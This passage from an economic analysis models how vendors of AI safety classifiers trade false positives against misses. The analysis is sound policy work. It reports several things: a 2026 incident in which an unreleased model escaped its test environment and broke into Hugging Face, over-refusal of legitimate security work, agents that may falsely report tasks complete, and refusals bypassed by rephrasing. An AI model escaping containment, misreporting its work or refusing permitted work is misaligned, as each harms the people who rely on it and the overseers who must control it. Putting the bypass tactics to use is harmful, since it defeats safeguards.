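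If both vendors choose the same threshold, they earn nothing. If one lowers its threshold and the other raises its threshold by the same amount, the gaps between their false positive rates and between their false negative rates both widen, and both vendors earn more. For example, when one vendor has a 26% false positive rate and a 9% false negative rate, and the other has the reverse, each charges 0.17 and earns 0.084. They therefore keep moving apart until the first blocks everything and the second blocks nothing, at which point each charges 1 and earns 0.5.

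Customers at that point are paying for something they could do for free. Anyone can let every request through by not installing a classifier, and anyone can block every request by not launching the product. With the two weights adding up to one, letting everything through costs a customer 1 − α and blocking everything costs α. A customer who buys nothing therefore faces a cost of

$$\min(\alpha,\; 1-\alpha)$$

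The formula is zero at both extremes and peaks at one half in the middle. A customer who cares only about false positives has no use for a classifier, and one who cares only about misses should shut the product down. The most valuable customers care about both errors, because neither of those free alternatives suits them. In the main model, by contrast, the extreme customers are the most loyal to their vendors and keep prices up.

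At the prices the main model predicts for the running example, about 41% of customers would rather take a free alternative. The vendors respond by cutting their prices, from 0.067 to 0.037 for the low-miss vendor and from 0.083 to 0.048 for its rival. About a third of customers still buy nothing, and the rewards for investment look different:

| Change of 0.02 | Effect on own revenue if everyone must buy | Effect with free alternatives |
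|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor cuts misses | +27% | +40% |
| Low-miss vendor cuts false positives | −7% | +4% |
| Low-miss vendor raises false positives | +7% | −4% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts false positives | +19% | +23% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts misses | −2% | +10% |

Each vendor still gains most from reducing the type of error it already handles better, so some incentive to specialise remains. But it now also gains slightly from reducing the other type, and no longer gains from increasing it. A better all-round classifier wins customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and in this example that slightly outweighs the fiercer price competition.

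The free alternatives also keep the vendors from moving to the ends of the error curve, since a vendor can't charge for blocking everything. The vendors still specialise, but both products work as classifiers. In the example with bell-shaped scores, a numerical calculation has one vendor settling at a false-positive rate of roughly 28% and a false-negative rate of roughly 8%, and the other at the reverse. Each charges about 0.08 and serves about 30% of customers.

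### Thresholds without prices

In all the versions of the model so far, price competition leads vendors to choose different thresholds. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) remove prices in *A Market for Accuracy* and find that rivals still choose different thresholds.

In their model, two providers each try to attract as many users as possible. Each user has a true label and picks a provider that classifies them correctly. If both providers are right, the user picks one at random, and if neither is, the user picks neither. A provider therefore gains one user by being right when its rival is wrong, but only half a user on average when both are right.

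Suppose a provider considers setting its threshold below a rival's. It would then flag some users whom the rival lets through. It gains one for each harmful user it flags, since the rival gets that user wrong, and loses a half for each harmless one, since the two providers would have shared that user. It should therefore keep lowering its threshold until harmful users at that score are half as common as harmless ones. By the same reasoning, a provider that goes above its rival should stop where harmful users are twice as common as harmless ones. Einav and Rosenfeld prove that, if the ratio of harmful to harmless users rises steadily with the score, the best reply to any threshold is one of these two stopping points, unless the range of available thresholds ends first.

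The theorem gives the split a definite size. With the bell curves from before, two standard deviations apart, and equally many harmful and harmless users, the two providers end up here:

| | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 26% | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 9% | 26% |
| Most accurate threshold | 16% | 16% |

The rates are close to those that prices and free alternatives produced, but the mechanism is different. Each provider gives up some accuracy, and is right about 83% of users instead of 84%, in order to be right about different people from the other provider. Together they serve 91% of users, while two identical providers would serve 84%.

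The split between providers shrinks as classifiers improve. If the bell curves are four standard deviations apart, one provider's two error rates are about 3% and 1.5% and the other's are the reverse, a difference few customers would notice. Einav and Rosenfeld likewise found in simulations that providers choose the same threshold and share the whole market when the two groups are easy to tell apart, and choose thresholds further apart as the groups overlap more. In the main model, by contrast, better technology does not discourage specialisation.

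The prediction also requires the two groups to be of similar size. If only 1% of users are harmful, harmful users become half as common as harmless ones only at a very high score. With the curves two standard deviations apart, both providers would have false-positive rates below 0.2%, but one would miss 83% of harmful users and the other 95%. The providers would still differ a little, but both would specialise in avoiding false positives, because the model values every user equally and a large harmless majority therefore outweighs the harmful minority.

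Einav and Rosenfeld also ran the competition on real data about defendants' re-arrests and people's incomes, with classifiers that do more than move a threshold. With two providers and a standard linear method, both won more users on every dataset than they would have by maximising accuracy, with gains of between 4% and 61%. In one run with three providers, the first mover took the largest share, 36%, with a classifier that was right less than half the time, because it had found a group that the other two got wrong. In a market with two providers, neither can hold more than two thirds of the users served.

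The model assumes that users choose a provider that is right about their own request, which fits safety classifiers poorly. A company buys one classifier for all its traffic before knowing which requests it will get right, and a person sending a harmful request is unlikely to seek out the provider that correctly blocks it. Einav and Rosenfeld defend the assumption as a shorthand for reputation and hindsight, which build up over time, but this is easier to accept for personal recommendations than for moderation. Their result does show that providers have an incentive to differ even without prices, though that incentive is then limited.

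### When something else matters more

In Kumar's model, vendors differ only in their error rates. Real products differ in many ways, and two papers from the 1990s suggest that rivals do not try to differ in all of them.

*The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Ansari, Economides and Steckel, 1996) extends the model of two shops on a street to a square. Each dimension of the square is a product characteristic. Each customer has a favourite point, and their dissatisfaction with a product grows with its squared distance from that point. Two firms choose their positions and then set prices. They end up at opposite ends on one characteristic and together in the middle on the other.

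If customers care at least 2.46 times as much about one characteristic as the other, the firms can only split on that one. If the weights are closer, they can split on either, though both earn more by splitting on the more important one. Opposite corners of the square aren't stable. Once the firms are far apart on one characteristic, price competition is mild, so either firm can move to the middle on the other and gain customers without making it much fiercer. The paper's example is chocolate ice cream, whose fat content ranged from zero to about 22 grams per 100 grams, while sugar stayed near 25 grams in all brands. In *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, Irmen and Thisse (1996) prove a similar result for any number of characteristics. If one is important enough, firms differ as much as possible on that one and match on all the rest.

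Neither model describes error rates directly. Ice cream buyers disagree about the best amount of fat, whereas everyone would like both error rates to be zero. We can, however, test the idea in Kumar's model by adding another source of loyalty. Suppose each vendor's classifier works most smoothly on a different cloud platform, customers are spread evenly between the platforms whatever their α, and a customer fully committed to one platform would lose 0.20 by using the vendor suited to the other. The low-miss vendor then charges 0.192 and earns 0.0918. Cutting either its misses or its false positives by 0.02 raises its earnings to 0.0951.

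The vendor no longer has an incentive to specialise. Platform loyalty protects its price, so a better product attracts more customers regardless of which error became smaller, and the vendor will work on whichever error is cheaper to reduce. This holds whenever the other source of loyalty is strong enough that each vendor keeps some customers at every value of α.

Vendors that compete on speed, or give the classifier away with another product, may already differ enough that they don't need to differ in their balance of false positives and false negatives. This may be the most serious threat to the prediction, because it requires nothing unusual of customers. Ansari and colleagues also warn that someone who measures only some characteristics of products in a real market may find them nearly identical and miss the one on which they differ.

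### A single seller

If a vendor with no competitors would also sell classifiers with lopsided errors, finding such products on the market would be weak evidence that competition produced them.

In 2018 Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin analysed a closely related problem, in which a monopolist sells information to buyers choosing between two actions. Each buyer has a private belief θ, the probability that the first of two possible states is true, and gains 1 by choosing the action that fits the true state. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends the analysis. Perfect information is worth min(θ, 1 − θ) to a buyer, which is the same formula as the cost of the free alternatives to a classifier. The formulas match because, if the first state means "harmful", a buyer with belief θ values every pair of error rates exactly as a customer with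 an FP weight of 1 − θ does, so the results carry over.

The most profitable products are one-sided, meaning that they make at most one type of error. They need not be specialised, because a product with no errors also counts as one-sided, and it is often the only one the monopolist sells. For example, if customers are spread evenly over all values of α, the monopolist sells only the perfect classifier, at a price of 1/4, and customers with α between 1/4 and 3/4 buy it.

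Selling a deliberately flawed second product can be profitable when customers fall into distinct groups. Consider an example that translates beliefs used by Falconer and colleagues into weights. Some customers have α = 0.4 and would block everything if they had no classifier, and others have α = 0.8 and would let everything through. If more than a third are in the first group, the seller charges that group 0.40 for the perfect classifier. It charges the second group 0.10 for a version that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all harmful requests. The first group also values the flawed version at only 0.10, so those customers have no reason to switch to it.

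The seller could supply everyone with the perfect product at no extra cost, but it also sells a cheaper, damaged version so that it can charge different prices. It damages that version in the way that least bothers the people who buy it. If both groups of buyers would do the same thing without a classifier, the seller can't use a damaged version to separate them, so it either sells everyone the perfect product or sells to only one group.

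How much the flawed versions add to the seller's revenue depends on how many actions buyers can choose from. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) finds that when buyers have two actions, selling only perfect information always earns at least half of the maximum revenue. With more actions, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of actions, and so can the number of products in the best menu. A customer has more than two actions if it can warn a user or send a request to a human reviewer, as well as block or allow the request. *Selling Information* (2018) finds that with a rich enough set of actions, the seller offers a continuum of products, each with two possible signals, one of which is always right.

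These buyers differ in what they believe. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) studies buyers who share a belief but face different decisions, which describes classifier customers more naturally. In a symmetric setting, the seller does best by offering either perfect information or a range of signals that are sometimes the truth and sometimes noise. The noisy signals would err in both directions, so one-sided products aren't a general feature of monopoly either.

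All these sellers can supply perfect information, which no classifier vendor can do. The nearest real equivalent is a vendor that sells its best classifier to nearly everyone and perhaps a cheaper, lopsided version to some. A monopolist would then sell lopsided products as a sideline, whereas in the main model two competitors sell only lopsided products.

The table sorts the changes by what they do to the prediction that vendors work on different errors.

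| Change to the model | What vendors do | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All customers weigh the two errors in the same ratio | Work on whichever error weighs more, or either if they weigh the same | Removes or reverses it |
| Some customers weigh both errors equally, the rest have opposed weights | The vendor with the lower total error gains from any cut; the other may lose from any cut | Weakens it, and breaks it at a modest share |
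| One vendor is worse on both errors, with very unequal gaps | The weaker vendor survives and works on its smaller gap; the better one extends its larger lead | Keeps it |
| One vendor is worse on both errors, with similar gaps | The better vendor takes the market and works on its smaller lead | Reverses it |
| Customers can block everything or nothing for free | Each vendor gains from cutting either error, but most from its stronger one | Weakens it |
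| Both vendors use one error curve, with the free alternatives | Choose clearly different thresholds, well short of the extremes | Keeps it, within limits |
| No prices; users choose whoever classifies them correctly | Choose different thresholds, which converge as classifiers improve | Weakens it |
| Customers care more about some other characteristic | Cut whichever error is cheaper to reduce | Removes it |
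| One seller instead of two | Sells its best product, sometimes with a lopsided cheaper version | Mostly removes it |

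## Would specialisation leave harmful requests undetected?

Even if vendors specialise as Kumar predicts, one of them would still work to reduce misses. Harmful requests could go undetected anyway if misses mostly hurt people other than the buyers, or if people with harmful aims seek out the product that misses most.

### The average miss rate

In the running example, the low-miss vendor serves 44% of customers and misses 5% of harmful requests. The low-alarm vendor serves 56% and misses 10%. If every customer receives the same number of harmful requests, the share missed across the market is

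$$0.444 \times 5\% + 0.556 \times 10\% = 7.8\%$$

The table recalculates this average from Kumar's pricing formulas after various changes by the vendors.

| Change | Low-miss vendor's FN rate | Low-alarm vendor's FN rate | Low-miss vendor's share | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 44% | 7.8% |
| Low-miss vendor cuts misses by 2 points | 3% | 10% | 47% | 6.7% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts false positives by 2 points | 5% | 10% | 43% | 7.8% |
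| Both of these cuts | 3% | 10% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts misses by 2 points | 5% | 8% | 41% | 6.8% |
| Low-alarm vendor raises its threshold (FP rate 18%, FN rate 13%) | 5% | 13% | 47% | 9.3% |

When both vendors invest in reducing the type of error they already handle better, the average miss rate falls by one percentage point. But the low-alarm vendor's classifier, which more than half of the market uses, still misses 10% of harmful requests, however good the rival's becomes. In this model, the neglect of misses affects only customers who chose a product with more misses because they wanted fewer false positives or a lower total cost.

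In the last row, the low-alarm vendor specialises by moving its threshold instead of improving its classifier. Its revenue rises by 23%, but the market's average miss rate also rises, to 9.3%. In the earlier example of two vendors sharing one error curve, the average miss rate rises from 16% to about 17% when the vendors move apart from the middle threshold. Specialisation can therefore raise total misses when vendors only move their thresholds, although it lowers them when vendors specialise through research.

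These averages also assume that harmful requests are spread evenly across customers, which is probably false because a customer who receives few of them has good reason to worry more about false positives. Suppose the number of harmful requests a customer receives is proportional to 1 − α. The low-miss vendor then has 44% of the customers but handles 69% of the harmful requests, and the average miss rate in the original example is 6.5% instead of 7.8%. Customers' choices therefore place the low-miss classifier where most harmful requests arrive, provided that the people sending them don't move to the other vendor's customers.

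### Harm to people outside the sale

Kumar's model counts only the harm that customers weigh when they buy, but much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude models to break into companies and demand money. They reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records and, after breaching a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its client organisations. These attackers got past Anthropic's own safeguards, not a purchased classifier, but a miss by a purchased classifier could also harm people such as the airline's passengers, who have no say in which classifier a company buys.

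A small change to the model accounts for this. Let *t* be the share of the harm from a miss that customers take into account. A customer's cost is then

$$\alpha \times \text{FP rate} + t\,(1-\alpha) \times \text{FN rate} + \text{price}$$

Customers choose as they would if the FN gap were *ta* instead of *a*, so all of Kumar's pricing formulas still work with that substitution. Customers who ignore half of the harm treat the five-point FN gap in the running example as 2.5 points.

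Customers may also care more about false positives than Kumar assumes. We can model this by making the number of customers at each α proportional to α, so that customers with α = 0.8 are four times as common as those with α = 0.2. This requires solving for the prices again. The table compares both changes with the original model.

| | Original model | Customers ignore half the harm from misses | Population skewed toward high α |
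|---|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor's share | 44% | 40% | 35% |
| Average miss rate | 7.8% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Low-miss vendor's gain from cutting misses by 0.02 | 0.0080 | 0.0038 | 0.0042 |
| Low-alarm vendor's gain from cutting false positives by 0.02 | 0.0087 | 0.0088 | 0.0109 |

Sales shift toward the low-alarm vendor, but the average miss rate hardly changes. The incentive to invest changes much more. In the original model, the two vendors gain about equally from further reducing the type of error each already makes less often. In both variants, the low-alarm vendor gains more than twice as much as its rival.

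Suppose each improvement costs 0.006. In the original model, both vendors pay for it, and the average miss rate falls to 6.8%. In both variants, only the low-alarm vendor pays, and the average miss rate stays at 8.0% or 8.3%, depending on the variant. If customers ignored the harm from misses, the low-miss vendor would still sell to a third of them by charging a low price, but it would earn nothing extra by missing less. A market could therefore look healthy for years, with two vendors and a tolerable average miss rate, while only one kind of error became less common.

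The vendor invests too little if it gains less from an improvement than the improvement is worth to everyone affected. In the original model, the low-miss vendor gains 0.0080 from a cut that saves only 0.0067 in errors, so its incentive to invest is, if anything, too strong. When customers ignore half the harm, it gains 0.0038 from a cut worth 0.0064 once the harm to outsiders is included. The two figures are equal when customers count about 84% of the harm, so in this example the vendor underinvests only if they count less than that.

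Classifier customers have reasons to count some of the harm to outsiders. The model-sharing site Civitai hosted AI image models that people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its credit card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site banned models of real people soon afterwards, citing payment processors and new legislation. The women in the images were not Civitai's customers, but harm to them still damaged its business. Legal duties can also give companies a reason to count such harm.

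This kind of pressure works best when outsiders can trace the harm to a product. Journalists could see what Civitai hosted by looking at its pages. An airline passenger whose stolen records are offered for sale is unlikely to learn which AI system helped the thief, let alone which classifier failed to flag the request. The 84% mark seems easier to reach for offensive images that carry a product's name than for fraud or hacking.

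False positives hurt outsiders too. If a classifier refuses to tell a nurse about a dangerous dose, the patient may suffer, and if it blocks a security engineer's work, the people who rely on the engineer's software stay exposed. Economic theory gives this as much weight as the harm from misses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI that may turn out to be unsafe, a different decision from buying a classifier but one with the same structure. The firm in their model pays for part of the harm and collects part of the benefit. With a single firm, private and social incentives agree only if

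$$\frac{\text{harm to others}}{\text{firm's liability}} = \frac{\text{benefit to others}}{\text{firm's profit}}$$

If customers ignore half of the harm from both errors, both gaps shrink by half and the market shares return to 44% and 56%. The gains from investment fall to 0.0040 for the low-miss vendor and 0.0043 for the low-alarm vendor, so the tilt toward false positives disappears, although both vendors have less reason to improve. Similarly, a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm it does will still release at the right time if it also captures only a quarter of the benefit. The market neglects misses in particular only if customers ignore a larger share of the harm from misses than of the harm from false positives. That seems likely for hacking and weapons, where a single miss can hurt many strangers, but it is much less clear for medical questions.

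### The weakest product

The average miss rate is a poor guide if people with harmful aims can choose which product to use. In the running example, someone who tries products from both vendors' customers and chooses the more permissive one faces a 10% miss rate, not the 7.8% average. The low-miss vendor's improvement from 5% to 3% does not help stop that person.

In the first table, a two-point cut in misses by either vendor lowers the market average to just under 7%. But for misusers who switch to the product that misses more, only the low-alarm vendor's cut makes a difference, lowering the miss rate they face from 10% to 8%. That vendor would lose about 2% of its revenue by making the cut, whereas the low-miss vendor would gain 27% from its own. The model therefore predicts that only the low-miss vendor will make the cut, which leaves the miss rate unchanged for misusers who can switch.

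Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a shared good isn't always the sum of people's contributions. Where each person is responsible for one link of a chain, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In other cases, only the largest contribution matters, a rule he called best-shot.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems. Each party chooses how much effort to put into keeping a system working, bears the cost of that effort, and benefits if the system works. In a weakest-link system, where only the lowest effort counts, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore determines the system's reliability. Varian also finds that when parties' costs differ, adding more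 parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have a lower ratio than anyone already there.

The same arithmetic applies to error rates. Suppose each vendor's FN rate is drawn at random from an even spread between 5% and 15%. The average vendor misses 10% of harmful requests, however many vendors there are. The worst of two misses 11.7% on average, the worst of five 13.3% and the worst of ten 14.1%. More competitors would give honest customers more choice, but would also let dishonest customers find a weaker classifier.

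Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a shared good less severely under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, since nobody can count on others to make up for their own slack. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free ride least under this rule. This doesn't carry over well to classifiers. People who contribute to a weakest-link good all suffer when it fails, but a low-alarm vendor loses very little when one of its misses helps a swindler rob a stranger. In Varian's terms, the vendor's benefit from preventing the harm is close to zero, which makes it the party that determines the outcome.

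The low-miss vendor will keep improving even if its rival does not, because its customers pay for fewer misses in their own products. The comparison with a chain is also too pessimistic here, since Varian's parties have no reason to do more than the weakest one.

Varian shows that making parties pay for every failure does not, in general, produce the right amount of effort in the weakest-link case. A required standard of care does, because only parties that fall short of it pay for the damage. For classifiers, this suggests setting a maximum false-negative rate instead of rewarding the best detector, but a maximum could produce many more false positives. If 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, replacing the low-alarm product with the low-miss one catches 50 more harmful requests and flags 9,900 more harmless ones. The switch is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful request justifies 198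 more false positives.

### Does misuse move between providers?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the report followed most of the original plan. OpenAI found matching posts online, including cartoons labelled as AI-generated that its own models didn't appear to have made.

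The campaign went ahead despite the refusal but achieved little. Its videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular cartoon OpenAI found on one art site had 108 views. OpenAI cannot say whether the campaign would have done better with ChatGPT's help. The user's reports on other operations mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines, so the operators had alternatives to ChatGPT.

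The move that followed Civitai's ban is easier to measure. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had copied over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. They gave the files bland names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face. Some may have gone elsewhere, and users were still uploading more. Even so, moving the models took organised effort, and anyone who wanted them now had to know where to look.

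The security company ReliaQuest reports a similar drift on criminal forums, with criminals increasingly manipulating mainstream models or switching to uncensored open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication, quotes a forum user from the same research who complained that GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now." Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models give attackers more options outside monitored services.

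Misuse may also shift between one company's models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The attackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They may have chosen these models because the safeguards are weaker, but they may also have had less access to the newer models, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

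All this evidence concerns refusals, bans and safeguards in general. None of these sources documents anyone switching from a product whose classifier misses few harmful requests to one whose classifier raises few false alarms. They do show that some determined people look for alternatives, as the weakest-link argument requires.

Many people who misuse AI are less determined. Somebody who types a threat or a question about self-harm into whatever chatbot is open is unlikely to compare false-negative rates first. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that most criminals who had adopted AI used mainstream products rather than ones built for crime, and that beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. They also found encouraging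 signs that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm. This suggests that most offenders could not easily move to an unprotected model, because guardrails would then have achieved very little.

Varian's model of an attacker and a defender helps to explain the difference. Each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it has at stake. If that cost is lower relative to the stake for the defender than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. If it is lower for the attacker, the attacker keeps trying however hard the defender works. An idle user with little to gain would give up, while a state agency with hundreds of staff would keep trying.

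Ease of use therefore matters as much as the miss rate. Hughes and colleagues contrast misuse that takes specialist skill with misuse that a public product allows straight away. Their example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early 2026, people used its image generator to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The product already had a huge audience, so nobody needed to search for it. A classifier that misses fewer harmful requests than another can still allow more harm if its product is more widely used.

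Misuse that does move may go to open-weight models, in which case the two vendors' classifiers are not the relevant comparison. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of leading open-weight models in 2026 and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers can't force anyone to run a classifier on a downloaded model, and the remaining safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. Cost is no obstacle either, since a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

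An unfiltered model has a false-negative rate of 100%. If a tenth of harmful requests move to such a model and the rest stay where they are, the share that passes unflagged rises from 7.8% to 17%. The low-miss vendor's two-point improvement then lowers it to 16%. How vendors divide false positives and false negatives between them makes little difference against people willing and able to run their own model, because neither vendor supplies the weakest product.

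Specialisation could matter most for misuse between these extremes, by people who are persistent enough to try another chatbot but can't run a model themselves, or who need abilities that open-weight models won't have for another few months. These people may find it easiest to get help from chatbots that use the low-alarm vendor's classifier. A better classifier would at least slow them down. If each rewording of a request had an independent chance of getting through, a person would need about seven attempts for an even chance of success against a classifier with a 10% miss rate, and about fourteen against one with a 5% miss rate.

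## Do real customers weigh the two errors in opposite ways?

Kumar's main model requires that customers with more to lose from misses have less to lose from false positives. Customers seem to disagree about which error is worse, most visibly when security teams are involved. But there is much less reason to think that having a lot to lose from one error means having little to lose from the other. A bank or a hospital may have a lot to lose from both.

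### Disagreement without opposed weights

Suppose two customers agree that one miss is as bad as 50 false positives, but 1% of the first customer's requests are harmful and 8% of the second's. With one false positive as the unit of cost, their weights per 100 requests are:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Weight on the FN rate | Weight on the FP rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 × 50 = 50 | 99 |
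| 8% | 8 × 50 = 400 | 92 |

The first customer minds the FP rate about twice as much as the FN rate, while the second minds the FN rate more than four times as much as the FP rate. At equal prices, the first would buy from the low-alarm vendor in the running example and the second from the low-miss vendor. They disagree because the second customer minds false negatives far more than the first does, while its weight on false positives is only 7% lower.

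This weakens the prediction. Suppose every customer puts a weight of 0.5 on the FP rate, and their weights on the FN rate are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving for the prices again gives these changes in a vendor's own revenue when it cuts one error rate by 0.02:

| Change | Opposed weights (main model) | Equal weights on false positives, varying weights on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor cuts misses | +27% | +131% |
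| Low-miss vendor cuts false positives | −7% | +44% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts false positives | +19% | +21% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts misses | −2% | +7% |

Each vendor still gains most from reducing the error it already handles better, but neither loses by reducing the other. When the low-miss vendor flags fewer harmless requests, its product improves by the same amount for every customer, so it can raise its price while its rival has to cut its own. The low-miss vendor's percentage changes are large partly because it starts out earning only 0.0056. If customers differ mainly in how many harmful requests they receive, vendors would therefore put more effort into reducing different errors, but neither would have a reason to neglect the other error.

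### Security teams and developers

The loudest complaints about false positives come from people who defend computer systems. They ask about malware and break-ins in the same words attackers use, so a classifier has trouble telling defenders from attackers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests that American students had sent to language models during a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Three models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

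The models refused students who said they were on the defending team or had permission 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Harder tasks might account for some of that gap, but when Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too.

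The three models date from 2024, and the refusals came from the models' own training instead of a separate classifier. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. Their figures show that this group gets unusually many false positives, but they don't show what it would give up to have fewer.

More recent complaints suggest that some of these users would give up a great deal. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work and an analyst has to do it by hand. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-hosted model, which refused, so the company lost time switching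 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a similar case involving one software engineer, who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security weaknesses in a product the engineer was building. The tool found one that needed a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the repair. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days and handing over an identity document, and instead used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to confirm and fix the weakness.

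These users fit one end of Kumar's range quite well. Their colleagues send few truly harmful requests, so misses do them little harm, while a false positive can leave a security hole open during an attack. They care no less about harm than other customers do, but in their work it comes mostly from false positives.

They may not be good customers for a low-alarm vendor, though. Hugging Face and the developer both turned to a model that would do the work rather than look for a classifier with a better balance of errors. Bianco likewise advises security teams to keep a fallback for when their model refuses, or to use a model that doesn't refuse at all. Customers who can do without a classifier for free won't pay a low-alarm vendor much.

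Bianco also concedes that the same guardrails make sense, and may even be welcome, in ordinary business. A company could therefore want few misses from the classifier on its customer-service chatbot and few false positives from the one its security team uses. Kumar gives each customer one weight and one classifier, but such a company has two weights and might reasonably buy from both vendors.

False positives may also be becoming more harmful in developers' tools. A person can rephrase a refused request and try again. Campbell and colleagues point out that a software agent working on its own may fail instead, and could report the task as complete while the system is still exposed. Anyone who sells such agents would then weigh false positives more heavily, but wouldn't weigh misses any less, because an agent that acts on a harmful request can also do more damage than a chatbot that answers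 one.

### Platforms and children's services

On a social platform, the two errors hurt different people. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in working AI systems, puts the cost of a wrongly filtered post mainly on whoever published it and the cost of a missed one on whoever has to read it. The platform must weigh one group against the other. If it decides that a false positive is ten times as costly as a miss, it should filter a post only when the probability that the post is bad exceeds

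$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

With the weights reversed, the same rule would have it filter anything above 0.09. The ten-to-one weighting is only an illustration, and the paper leaves the real choice to the people who set a product's policy. Two platforms with identical technology could reasonably choose very different thresholds.

Advertisers also have reasons to avoid both errors. They don't want their brand beside offensive posts, but *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that over-blocking leaves them fewer places to advertise because it excludes benign content.

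Readers disagree with each other too. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), a study of people building filters for their own feeds, some participants cared most that the filter removed only what it should. One was frustrated by "really crazy people" but wanted to know what they were saying. Others wanted to catch as much as possible, even if the filter also removed harmless posts. These participants, who were choosing for themselves, disagreed in the way Kumar's model requires. But they were individuals who paid nothing, and a platform that buys one classifier for millions of readers has to average across their preferences.

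Some customers who seem to weigh the two errors differently actually disagree about what counts as harmful. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour* tested models against several definitions of harm. One definition treated blocking a request that merely mentions a harmful procedure as an error, although the paper says many real services might reasonably block it. Even if two customers weigh the errors identically, the one with the narrower definition will complain of false positives and the other will complain of misses. Letting each customer set the definition would satisfy both without requiring any vendor to specialise in either error.

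Services for children have a reason to choose a low-miss vendor, since a dangerous answer is worse for a child than no answer. But their preference also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 0.05% of requests to a homework helper are harmful, its operator should care more about the FN rate than the FP rate only if one miss is more than about 2,000 times as bad as one false positive. The operator may well judge that to be true of instructions on self-harm, but almost certainly not of swearing. It would then want a low-miss classifier for self-harm and one with few false positives for swearing.

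### Customers who may want both errors low

Banks and health firms are the customers most likely to have a lot at stake in both errors, while a hobbyist running a chatbot risks little from either. *Fairness On The Ground* contrasts the spam filter with cancer treatment, where either a false positive or a false negative can hurt the same patient. Similarly, someone who asks a health chatbot about the largest safe dose of a painkiller may be in pain or may be planning an overdose, and the wrong response is dangerous either way. A bank will lose some customers if it blocks them when they try to report a fraud, and it may have to answer to its regulator if its assistant helps a swindler write convincing letters.

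Customers who care more about one error would then also care more about the other, and even a modest share of such customers can remove vendors' incentive to specialise, as the earlier example with mixed customers showed.

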